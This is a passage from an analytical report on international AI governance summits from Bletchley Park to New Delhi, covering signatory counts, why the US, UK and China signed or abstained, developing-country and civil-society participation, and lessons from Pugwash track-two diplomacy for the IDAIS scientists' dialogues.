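The scientific report's ideas have reached other institutions. Daystar University in Kenya hosted a release of the 2026 edition, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. The evidence dilemma reappeared in July 2026 in the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel, probably because Bengio is involved in both reports. He co-chairs the panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

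There is better evidence that the network has had an effect, though on officials who run tests, not on ministers. Singapore and South Korea have pooled their methods, and the institutes of ten governments share a common text on how to evaluate a model. Neither step required any government to change its position on the dangers of AI.

Institutes could make more demanding use of the network by accepting one another's results instead of repeating the tests. That would save small institutes money and give them some influence over models they cannot obtain. The 2026 guidance on comparable tests makes this more feasible, but so far the members have offered it as advice to independent evaluators and have not promised to rely on one another's findings.

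## Which countries and groups attend, sign or stay out

Singapore and South Korea could test AI agents together because each had an institute with staff and methods to contribute. Most governments at the summits have neither a safety institute nor a frontier company, so high attendance does not show that many of them have any influence. A government can send delegates, endorse a declaration or help to write it, and may do one without the others. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, for example, endorsed the New Delhi declaration after India had published it, too late to change the text.

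### How many governments signed

| Text | Countries | International organisations | Total and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | 29 | European Union | 30 on 23 October 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 10 | European Union | 11 on 21 May 2024 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | European Union | 28 on 22 May 2024 |
| Paris Statement | 58 | European Union, African Union Commission | 60 on 11 February 2025 |
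| New Delhi Declaration | 89 | Two, apparently the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | 91 on 24 February 2026 |

The Bletchley total is one higher than on the day because New Zealand joined almost a year later, according to the UK government.

Counts of the New Delhi endorsers differ because governments kept joining. On 21 February 2026 the Indian government announced 88 endorsers, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) counts as 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS reported that the total had reached 91 by 24 February. Millennium Post's *AI for All* partially lists the endorsers, including the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Commentators who write of more than 90 countries are counting the organisations as countries.

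Sources disagree on how many signed the Paris declaration. On the summit's closing day, the French presidency listed 60 signatories in its *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and the Prime Minister of Canada published the same 60 names. CSIS counts 61, and *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, from the human-resources news site HRD, gives 64. Some signatories may have joined later, but the dated official lists support a count of 60.

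Digital Watch's longer list has 73 entries. It lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and includes non-state bodies such as the AI company Hugging Face, the Partnership on AI and the European consumer organisation BEUC. The French presidency's list has only states and two regional organisations, so whether a company or campaign group "signed" in Paris depends on which list one uses.

Country totals can also exaggerate geographical breadth. All 27 European Union members signed individually in Paris, as did the Union itself, and the members make up almost half of the 58 countries that signed.

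### How many came

Every government represented at Bletchley Park endorsed the declaration. Later hosts invited far more governments, and many attended without signing. The Paris signatories wrote of participants from over 100 countries, including academics and company staff as well as officials. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that over 90 other countries attended. By either count, more than a third of the countries did not sign that day. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to Millennium Post, and by that count roughly a quarter did not sign.

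A country can be missing from a list of signatories without having refused to sign. Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but do not appear in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, though the European Union's endorsement covered Ireland. A delegation may also lack authority to sign or be waiting for its ministry to clear the text.

Attendance figures are even less comparable. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives about 100 participants for Bletchley Park, over 1,000 for Paris and 600,000 for New Delhi. The Bletchley Park participants were invited delegates. The New Delhi summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation, and most of the 600,000 were visitors to the summit and its large public exhibition. The Indian figure is good evidence of public interest in AI, but it doesn't show how many people discussed the declaration.

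### China, the United States and Britain

| Government | Bletchley Park | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | Yes |

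**China.** The Chinese government does not appear to have explained its absence from the Seoul texts. One possible reason is that the countries involved were the United States and its allies or close partners. The ten countries in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) are the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The wording may also have mattered. In the Seoul Declaration, published by the UK government, the leaders called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that appears in neither the Bletchley nor the Paris text.

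But these reasons apply best to the leaders' meeting. The ministers' group listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* was much wider and included India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, but not China. China may be absent because the ministers planned to work out thresholds for severe risk, and it had endorsed only general concern at Bletchley Park. There is no official statement, so all of this is conjecture.

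China's return as a signatory in Paris is easier to explain. DW (2025) credits the co-hosts, France and India, with securing its support. The signatories also tied their work to the United Nations, where China prefers to discuss AI governance, and made no commitments on thresholds. Signing a text that the United States had refused also let China present itself as the more cooperative power without giving anything up.

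The United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Biden but refused to sign the Paris one three weeks after President Trump took office. It gave no official reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, so outsiders have had to infer one from Vice President Vance's speech, in which he warned against "excessive regulation". eWeek also connects the refusal to the statement's language on inclusive AI and to Vance's reluctance to cooperate with China, which had signed.

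The New Delhi summit allows a rough test of these explanations, because the United States endorsed its declaration after declining to sign the one in Paris. China endorsed both, so its signature alone cannot explain the US refusal in Paris, although relations between the two countries may have changed between the summits. Fear of regulation explains less than it seems to, because neither declaration regulates anything. Dislike of particular wording fits better, because the New Delhi text omits the Paris references to human rights, gender equality and consumer protection.

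The day before India published the declaration, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration establishes no such governance, so the United States gave up little by endorsing it. Refusing to endorse a second summit declaration in a row would have lost it some goodwill in a country where American companies do business. The endorsement does not suggest that the administration had moved closer to the view that led its predecessor to sign in Seoul.

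The British government cited the "national interest" in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement, according to Agence Europe. A spokesperson quoted by CSIS said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain signed other agreements at the same summit, according to HRD, which is consistent with an objection to this text in particular. A few weeks earlier Keir Starmer, the prime minister, had said that Britain would follow its own path and "test and understand AI before we regulate it".

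Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington when it refused to sign in Paris. A British minister, Alex Norris, denied this on television, eWeek reported, and CSIS accepts that the two countries refused for very different reasons. But Britain and the United States have made the same choice at every summit, which casts some doubt on that view. Bletchley Park and Seoul are weak evidence, because Britain was host or co-host and was bound to sign. New Delhi is better evidence, because the governments there went no further on global governance than in Paris, and on security they only noted the importance of understanding "potential security aspects". If Britain's stated objections had been decisive, it should have refused again. Instead it signed, along with the United States, China, France and Russia, as Odisha Bytes' *India Calls For ‘AI For All’* (2026) reported.

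A wish not to leave the United States isolated explains both of the British government's decisions, while the reasons it stated explain only one. The government may also have thought a second refusal was not worth a quarrel with India.

The attention to these two countries obscured other absences. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had endorsed both the Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' texts but are not on the Paris list of 11 February. In all, the Paris statement lost six governments that had agreed to stronger language on risk, though it gained many more.

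### Lower- and middle-income countries

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) describe a "glaring absence" of leadership in the early summits from the "Global Majority", which they define as countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation. Britain, South Korea and France led all of those summits.

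Three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American ones (Brazil and Chile) were among the 28 countries at Bletchley Park. Neither region had a country among the ten in the Seoul leaders' meeting. In Paris, seven of the 58 signatories were African and four were Latin American. India was a guest at Bletchley Park, co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted its own, which makes it the clearest example of a developing country gaining influence. But India also has a large technology industry and a market that AI companies want, and few other developing countries can offer that.

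Continuity also matters, because officials who know the other negotiators and the previous text can propose changes that might be accepted. Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important AI initiatives. Among African states, only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed at all three summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris.

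Seven African governments signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Two months later, Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. More than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries attended, and 49 of the African Union's 55 member states endorsed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, according to Okolo and Raji. The declaration came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund. A lack of interest in AI therefore does not explain the low number of African signatures in Paris. Distance and invitations account for some of the difference, but the Kigali agenda was also about African problems, such as jobs for a young workforce, infrastructure and data.

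A lack of money and expertise also limits influence. Okolo and Raji report that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide, and that training a leading AI model may cost a billion dollars by 2027. By July 2025 about 13 African countries had a national AI strategy or a draft policy, and a ministry without a strategy can give its negotiator little to ask for.

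### Signing a text and shaping it

Okolo and Raji argue that real inclusion means helping to shape an agreement from the start, and that being invited to the sidelines or signing a finished text is not enough. According to their survey, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none of them had signed it by July 2025. Egypt and Peru, by contrast, adhere to the OECD's AI principles although they do not belong to the OECD.

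Summit drafts are mostly private, so outsiders can seldom tell which government proposed a phrase, but the timing of the drafts offers some evidence about the negotiations. On 7 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit ended, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent its member governments the statement "to be adopted", noting only a small change to the title. The text had already been almost identical to the final version a week earlier. Four days was enough time for a government to decide whether to sign, but far too little to renegotiate the text among 60 parties.

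Belonging to a bloc helps a government while a summit declaration is being drafted. A small EU state can follow the draft through Brussels and object together with the 26 other members. A government with no such bloc depends on the host to send it the text early, which no rule requires. A late draft may therefore leave many invited governments with only the choice to sign or stay out.

### Companies, campaigners and academics

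Companies have had good access from the start. A handful of executives came to Bletchley Park, 16 companies made pledges at Seoul, and in New Delhi the heads of the largest American AI companies stood on stage with Prime Minister Modi. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers did not admit civil society groups that day, when heads of state and senior executives were present.

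Hickok and colleagues compare civil society participation across the summits. Few civil society groups took part at Bletchley Park. France set up a steering committee and working groups with outside members, but their influence varied and access to the main summit was restricted. India went further, with working groups, accredited events beforehand and civil society sessions on the official programme, but these sessions had little connection to the decisions on the declaration. The Indian government, they write, "granted" inclusion without negotiating its terms, so campaigners could speak on panels but had almost no say over the agenda.

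Hickok and her colleagues are not neutral, because their organisations ran a meeting of more than 400 people as one of the events around the New Delhi summit. But their account of who could enter on the fourth day matches that of Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, whom Alanoca and Okolo cite. Nelson welcomed the decision to open the summit to the public. She made her criticisms on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

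The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, during the Lunar New Year and at the start of Ramadan, which made attendance difficult for many Chinese and Muslim participants. The Geneva summit in June 2027 avoids both holidays, but other barriers will be worse there. Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, and citizens of many countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, need a visa to enter Switzerland. Hickok and colleagues expect fewer researchers and campaigners from poorer countries to attend unless the organisers make a special effort. Travel grants and early invitation letters would help, but someone has to budget for them, and the Swiss summit already depends on outside money.

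Events outside the official programme have become more organised. Alanoca and Okolo mention a symposium on participatory AI research, a colloquium for researchers from the Global South and AI Safety Connect, a meeting for people who work on AI safety. Academics and campaigners who cannot get into the main hall can at least meet one another there. But hosts may then treat these events as a sufficient answer to demands for a place in the official programme.

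Civil society groups also disagree with each other. In an article published before the Paris summit, which the European Civic Forum reproduced in *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025), Amnesty International and other groups accused political leaders of ignoring their warnings and seeing AI only in terms of growth and profit. They also called existential risks a distraction. Campaigners such as ControlAI had attacked the same summit for neglecting those risks. If both groups had taken part in the drafting, they would have asked for different declarations.

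### Are the summits trade fairs?

Hickok and colleagues write that the summits often resemble "trade shows showcasing industrial prowess". CSIS reports, for example, that France used its summit to announce more than €109 billion in investment commitments, and Fortune described the New Delhi summit as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The journalist Karen Hao warned in New Delhi that companies were also gaining control of the vocabulary. She thinks executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman mean something close to voluntary standards when they support "regulation".

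Organisers have answered critics mainly by pointing to consultation. British ministers told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of stakeholders before Bletchley Park, but these stakeholders were British, so the reply does not help researchers elsewhere, such as in Kenya. India could cite its open attendance and its working groups. France and India have had little reason to apologise for the investment pledges, which both governments announced as successes, since attracting investment is part of a summit's purpose for a host that wants data centres.

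On companies' influence over the declarations, Natorski argues that AI diplomacy looks like a meeting of equals but that states still make the decisions on the agenda, the negotiations and how soft law is carried out. Neither Alanoca and Okolo nor Hickok and colleagues identify a clause that a company wrote. Companies have little need to write one, because a government that hopes for a data centre will avoid wording that might put the investor off, even without lobbying.

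### Would a smaller club achieve more?

Political scientists call cooperation among a few selected states "minilateralism". Supporters of this approach for AI argue that rules for training the most capable models need to involve only the few governments with frontier developers, and that including others would add delays and objections. The Oxford Martin memo's proposal of a small core group for frontier AI is based on this reasoning.

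The Seoul leaders' meeting is the closest the summits have come to a small club. Its best result was the network of safety institutes, and no larger group of summit governments has produced comparable technical work, which is evidence for keeping the club small. But the United States belonged to the network and still stayed out of its last joint test, so small membership did not guarantee participation. The network also included Kenya, which was not in the leaders' group, and nothing suggests that Kenya slowed the others down.

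China is a larger obstacle to agreement than the number of governments involved. The United States and China have endorsed the same summit text only twice, at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi, and neither text committed governments to specific limits on AI. The United States endorsed the most specific undertaking so far, the ministers' plan for risk thresholds, but China did not. Removing the 80 or so governments with no frontier developers would not solve this. They did not prevent Washington and Beijing from agreeing in Seoul, where there were only 28 parties and China was not one of them.

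A club would therefore achieve more only if it included both the United States and China and both wanted a rule. Without China, it could still be useful for shared testing methods, which work among any group of willing institutes. It would be much less effective at limiting training, because American companies would object that their Chinese competitors were free to continue.

Some problems also require cooperation beyond the countries where AI developers are based. Anyone can download a model with published weights, and a company that dislikes the rules set by a small group of countries could train its next model in a data centre elsewhere. Police in Lagos or São Paulo must deal with AI-assisted fraud whoever built the model. A small group could start by agreeing rules on development, but cooperation against misuse would have to include more countries.

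### Does legitimacy need everyone?

Supporters of universal membership argue that people should have some say over decisions that affect them, and AI affects almost everyone. Alanoca and Okolo, along with Hickok and colleagues, draw on this principle when they ask for a larger role for poorer countries and civil society. Other countries might also resist a rule made by ten rich countries, even a sensible one.

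The New Delhi declaration has the most signatures of the summit texts. Its critics deny that this makes it the most legitimate, and their own reasoning supports them. A government that signs a finished text consents to it, which counts for something, but takes no part in deciding it. Most of the 91 endorsers also gave up nothing by signing. The United Nations already offers every state a seat, so another 80 signatures at a summit give governments little they could not get at the UN.

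A say in the drafting matters more, and it does not require 190 negotiators. The European Union already speaks for 27 countries. The African Union could do something similar, since 49 of its members agreed on a common text in Kigali and its Commission signed in Paris. One or two African governments could present that position during drafting on behalf of the continent. A continental position may be vague, the largest states may dominate it, and an African Union signature does not commit its members. But this arrangement would give countries outside the AI frontier an influence on the wording that they did not have at Bletchley Park or in Seoul.

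It would also require little of the host except time. If the Swiss government circulated its draft for the Geneva summit in the first months of 2027, the African Union's members could discuss it and propose changes together, whereas if they received it in the week of the summit they could only decide whether to sign.

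## How track-two talks work and how their influence can be tested

Negotiators already have opinions about which AI risks are real and which promises are feasible by the time a summit host circulates a draft. The organisers of track-two talks, such as the AI scientists' meetings that began in 2023, try to influence those opinions before then. Most of what scholars know about the method comes from older conflicts, especially from the Pugwash Conferences, where American, Soviet and other scientists began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957.

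### Money, people and ground rules

Track-two talks need a convener and a funder. The Pugwash conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for dialogue between East and West. The organisers wrote to wealthy people in several countries and received mostly small sums and refusals, according to Holden Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019). Then Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate, offered to pay if they met in Pugwash, the Canadian village where he kept a lodge. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended.

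Eaton later became a liability because his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and his 1960 Lenin Peace Prize gave anticommunists a reason to attack the conferences. The scientists eventually dropped him and then struggled to replace his money. In 1963 the American Pugwash group estimated that it needed $50,000 a year, roughly $500,000 in 2019 prices, and in most years it had about half that. Other sponsors have drawbacks too. A government grant can make talks look official, and a company that sells the technology under discussion will be suspected of steering them.

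Next, the convenor chooses the participants. Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* lists academics, religious leaders, retired senior officials and staff of non-governmental organisations among the usual ones. A minister's close adviser can pass on an idea the next morning but will hesitate to depart from the government's position, while an independent academic can speak freely but may have no access to officials. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist who ran unofficial Israeli–Palestinian workshops for more than twenty years, said in the Weatherhead Center's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman* that he preferred politically influential participants.

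Participants also need rules about what they may repeat. Pugwash meetings were mostly "off the record", and people attended as individuals, according to Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025). Many organisers now use the Chatham House rule, named after the London institute that devised it in 1927. Participants may use what they hear, but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. A scientist can therefore tell a ministry that a well-informed person on the other side thinks a ban is verifiable, without naming that person. A rule against repeating anything would protect speakers better, but it would also prevent participants from sharing useful ideas outside the meeting.

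In Kelman's kind of workshop, a facilitator runs the discussion. Kelman and Cohen, in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, explain that the setting, agenda and ground rules are meant to make people analyse the conflict together. Typically, each side explains its fears before both look for solutions that would address them. The facilitator helps the parties develop their own settlement rather than proposing one, according to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*. Pugwash meetings were closer to academic conferences, with papers and working groups.

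Some groups finish by writing a joint paper. People who accept a general idea often object to a particular sentence, so drafting shows how far they agree. The paper also gives officials wording that somebody on the other side has already accepted. A published paper reaches more readers than a private one, but participants with cautious governments may be unable to sign it.

After the meeting, participants brief the officials they know at home. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote in a 1972 report that the meetings mattered because well-informed people could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, found the report in a Moscow archive and quotes it in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023).

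Track-two talks usually need more than one meeting. At the Moscow conference of 1960, Pugwash participants proposed a smaller American–Soviet study group, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. Bernd Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) argues that the large conferences helped scientists make contact, but that they needed this smaller group to affect policy. By its twentieth anniversary, Pugwash had 223 participants from 47 countries, too many to discuss missiles candidly.

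### How ideas reach governments

Joseph Montville, who introduced the term "track two", defined its purposes broadly to include developing strategies, influencing public opinion and organising people and resources to help resolve a conflict. Later scholars concentrated on transfer, which is how the results of a meeting reach the government.

Kelman said his workshops were meant to change the participants and to carry those changes into political debate and decisions at home. He recognised that these purposes can conflict, because participants who come to understand the other side well may sound like its advocates when they return, and their own side may stop listening to them. The psychologist Ronald Fisher distinguished between changes in participants' attitudes and products such as a framework for a settlement. Officials who did not attend the talks can still read a framework, but they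 can encounter a changed attitude only through the participant who holds it.

The political scientist Peter Haas asked why governments listen to experts at all. In a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, he introduced a set of studies on "epistemic communities", meaning networks of specialists with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Leaders depend on such people most when they are uncertain about cause and effect. In the same issue, Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applied this idea to nuclear weapons. Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders based their expectations on experts' theories and models. Adler argues that a community of American experts developed the idea of arms control and that it then spread to the Soviet Union.

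Ideas from track-two talks can reach governments in several ways. In the simplest, a participant accepts an argument and repeats it to officials. A group can also supply draft wording. Millionshchikov claimed that governments had used several Pugwash proposals in working out treaties. Sometimes participants take office and bring the ideas with them. Two foreign-policy advisers to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, Georgy Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, had attended Pugwash conferences, and Gorbachev reportedly told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons.

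Personal trust can also be useful when official contact has broken down. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, passed messages between Washington and Hanoi through a French biologist he knew from Pugwash and one of the biologist's friends, who knew Ho Chi Minh. The attempt failed, but it let both governments explore terms during a war without publicly admitting it.

Unofficial meetings can also have an effect without supplying a specific proposal. According to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), their influence often lies in showing officials that a new approach to a problem is possible. This kind of influence is probably common but very hard to prove, because it leaves no text to compare.

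### Pugwash and the missile-defence treaty

The strongest claim for Pugwash's influence concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. The treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories and allowed each to defend only two sites, reduced to one in 1974. It stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

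American scientists had two reasons for a country to give up missile defences. The simplest answer to a defence is more missiles, so building defences would speed up the arms race. Defences would also make it more tempting to strike first in a crisis. Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 150. Against an attack with all 1,000, the defence makes little difference. But if one side strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's warheads, only 200 are left for retaliation, and the defence stops all but 50. Each side then has a reason to strike first, and knows that the other does too.

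These ideas were unfamiliar in Moscow, where military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. According to Frank von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American scientists put the argument to senior Soviet scientists in 1964 and proposed a treaty limiting missile defences. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical that January and more sympathetic later in the year. Rani Martin's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) reports that two Americans who met him before and after this change thought informal meetings in between had caused it.

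Soviet leaders took longer to accept the scientists' argument. In June 1967 Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin defended missile defences when President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary urged limits on them. The same year, a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed on the question at a Pugwash conference, which drew the leadership's attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the smaller study group that December. By the time formal negotiations began in 1969, the Soviet government was using the scientists' argument itself.

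Kubbig concludes that the conferences and the study group together helped bring about a "radical change" in the Moscow leadership's position. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, also thinks the scientists mattered, and shows that they had personal and institutional links to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to the few others who made the decision. Martin, who relies mainly on Evangelista's evidence, accepts that the scientists probably influenced the leaders but is less sure that their influence decided the outcome.

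She finds two possibilities about equally likely. Soviet leaders may still have hoped for an effective missile defence, in which case the scientists' warnings were crucial. Or their technical advisers may already have told them that such a defence would not work, in which case the leaders gave up something useless in exchange for a diplomatic success. By her estimate, the most celebrated case of track-two influence has only about an even chance of having been decisive.

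*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds to the doubt by arguing that the treaty succeeded because it served several purposes at once, including stability, disarmament and national advantage. Its supporters did not need to agree on why they wanted it, so a Soviet leader could have signed without accepting the American argument. Evangelista himself lists other pressures, such as the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War.

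The treaty's value is also disputable. Martin thinks it did little to slow the arms race, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly and neither country was close to building a national defence. In her view, its main benefit was that the two governments had publicly accepted a common way of talking about nuclear weapons, which made later negotiations easier.

### Claims about other treaties

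Pugwash's supporters credit it with much more. Millionshchikov's 1972 report lists six agreements that he thought had resulted from its proposals: the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Seabed Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty and the first limits on strategic missiles. ISYP, the movement's youth organisation, claims in *What is Pugwash?* that Pugwash had a formative role in five agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

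Both claims come from interested parties. As Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, Millionshchikov was trying to persuade the Soviet authorities to keep supporting the group. He may still have been right, but he had good reason to count generously. Gorbachev's remark to Rotblat calls for similar caution, because a statesman talking to a convenor is likely to be polite.

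After the ABM Treaty, the test ban is the best case for track-two influence. Karnofsky reports that people closely involved in the negotiations directly credited the Pugwash conferences. But fallout from nuclear tests had also caused a public outcry, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew died. The US State Department's history links the treaty's origins to that public concern. Pugwash scientists debated fallout from the beginning and may have added to the pressure, but nobody has separated their contribution from the protesters'.

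According to the publisher's description of *Unarmed Forces*, many observers think that such groups had negligible influence and that the Reagan administration alone deserves credit for ending the Cold War. Others have accused Western scientists of unwittingly serving Soviet foreign policy. However, Alison Kraft, Holger Nehring and Carola Sachse (2018) write in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and that it may also have influenced policy directly.

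### Four questions for any claim of influence

The disputes over Pugwash suggest four questions to ask when a convenor claims that unofficial talks influenced a government. The table applies them to the Soviet decision to limit missile defences.

| Question | Good evidence | Soviet decision on missile defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the idea exist in the unofficial talks first? | Dated papers or minutes older than the government's use of the idea | Largely yes. Soviet scientists heard it by 1964, though Americans had developed it elsewhere |
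| Did a participant have access to the people who decided? | Named contacts and dates | Yes. Senior scientists had links to Brezhnev and his colleagues |
| Does an official text or testimony show the link? | Distinctive wording, or an official's account of where the idea came from | Weakly. Officials used the argument, but few records show who gave it to them |
| Would it probably have happened anyway? | Other motives, other channels, or similar decisions by governments without such talks | Unclear. American officials made the same argument, and the technology looked poor |

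To pass the first question, an idea must have been in the talks before officials adopted it. Otherwise, the influence may have run the other way. The idea does not have to be new. Martin finds strong evidence that Pugwash participants spread the case against missile defences, but no evidence that they invented it.

A match between a group's proposals and official policy is weak evidence of influence on its own. If a group discusses 50 proposals over ten years, and governments adopt one in ten such proposals whatever the group does, five will become official policy. The convenor can then truthfully list them in a funding application. An unusual definition or number that appears in both the group's text and the official one is much better evidence, because two groups are unlikely to arrive at it separately.

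Access is easier to check, but its value depends on the political system. Evangelista notes that scientists had privileged access to Soviet leaders because they were respected, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. A few well-placed people could therefore matter more in Moscow than in Washington.

The last question is the hardest, because the talks' influence is the difference they made to the probability of an outcome. If Soviet leaders had a 70 per cent chance of accepting limits without the scientists and an 85 per cent chance with them, the talks added 15 percentage points and would deserve some of the credit for the treaty. A reader of Martin's study similarly objected that leaders who already favoured a policy needed only a nudge.

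Martin argues that nudges can matter a great deal during a window of opportunity, when leaders want an agreement for their own reasons and are choosing what to put in it. Kubbig also stresses timing, along with lasting networks and a search for common interests. Convenors cannot create the window, so the most they can do through regular meetings is have people and proposals ready when it opens.

Scholars study Pugwash because major treaties followed it, so the case is also weak evidence of how often unofficial talks achieve anything. Martin replies that she wanted to know how much such talks can achieve at their best, and that a few great successes could justify many failures. That reasoning works for a charity that can fund many dialogues, but it gives an official less reason to expect much from any one of them.

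### What can go wrong

The most common failure is probably that people without access to officials hold a good discussion, write a sensible paper and send it to a ministry where nobody reads it. Martin suspects that talks are also less promising when participants meet rarely or do not trust one another.

Officials sometimes worry that outsiders will interfere with diplomacy. In the *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, a former senior American official recalls telling foreign governments more than once that Washington had nothing to do with some unofficial initiative. The official came to think that well-run talks complement diplomacy by doing what governments cannot.

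Unofficial talks can also take the place of official ones. The secret Oslo talks of 1993 began between two Israeli academics and representatives of the Palestine Liberation Organisation while official delegations were meeting in Washington. Most members of those delegations knew nothing about the Oslo talks, which produced an agreement that the official talks had not. Ülkü Demirdöğen, in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, credits Kelman's earlier workshops with helping to prepare the way. But a government can also welcome unofficial talks, such as annual meetings of scientists, because they make it look engaged while its ministers avoid negotiating.

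A different problem arises when one side speaks under instruction. The Chinese Communist Party chose its Pugwash delegates for political reliability, told them what line to take and questioned them when they returned. China stopped attending in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test. The historian Gordon Barrett believes that China had used the meetings partly to hide its nuclear ambitions. John Krige, who reviewed Barrett's work for the forum that Evangelista introduced, thinks this is unfair because other countries also had strategies. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, expressed views that were common in Washington without needing instructions to do so.

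Talks can be useful even when governments instruct their delegates. The Soviet government at first wanted to use Pugwash for propaganda and monitored its delegation closely. Evangelista suspects that a participant from the KGB reported directly to the leadership, and those reports would have given Soviet leaders the American case against missile defences. The other side can also learn from instructed delegates, as long as it treats what they say as their government's position.

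Experts who share assumptions may also leave out alternatives. By the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates at Pugwash took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, while many of their Japanese colleagues wanted to abolish the weapons and thought accepting deterrence betrayed the 1955 manifesto. The missile-defence argument would have made little sense without a shared belief in deterrence, so narrowing the discussion probably helped produce a treaty. It also meant the governments heard less from people who disagreed with both superpowers.

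Secrecy makes all these problems harder to detect. In *Pugwash literature review*, Paul Rubinson (2019) writes that the conferences' privacy is an obstacle to research, and many government records on nuclear policy are still classified. Evangelista found less than he had hoped even with access to Soviet archives, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Convenors are usually the only people who can describe what happened, and they also need to raise money for the next meeting.

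Convenors could make later checks easier, with little effort, by depositing a dated summary of each meeting with a university archive, to be opened after, say, ten years. If a government adopted one of the ideas in the meantime, historians could at least establish whether the meeting had discussed it first. Participants might speak less freely if they knew a record existed, so the summary should list proposals without naming who made them, as the Chatham House rule already requires.

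## Scientists' dialogues and their joint statements

Chinese and Western AI scientists began meeting in October 2023 in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its four convenors are Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The scientists publish a signed statement after each meeting, so anyone can compare its wording with later official documents. The Pugwash scientists, by contrast, met mostly off the record, and historians have had to search archives to learn what reached their governments.

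FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, organised the first meeting. Two people who helped with it then founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

| Place | Date | Partners | Main new proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
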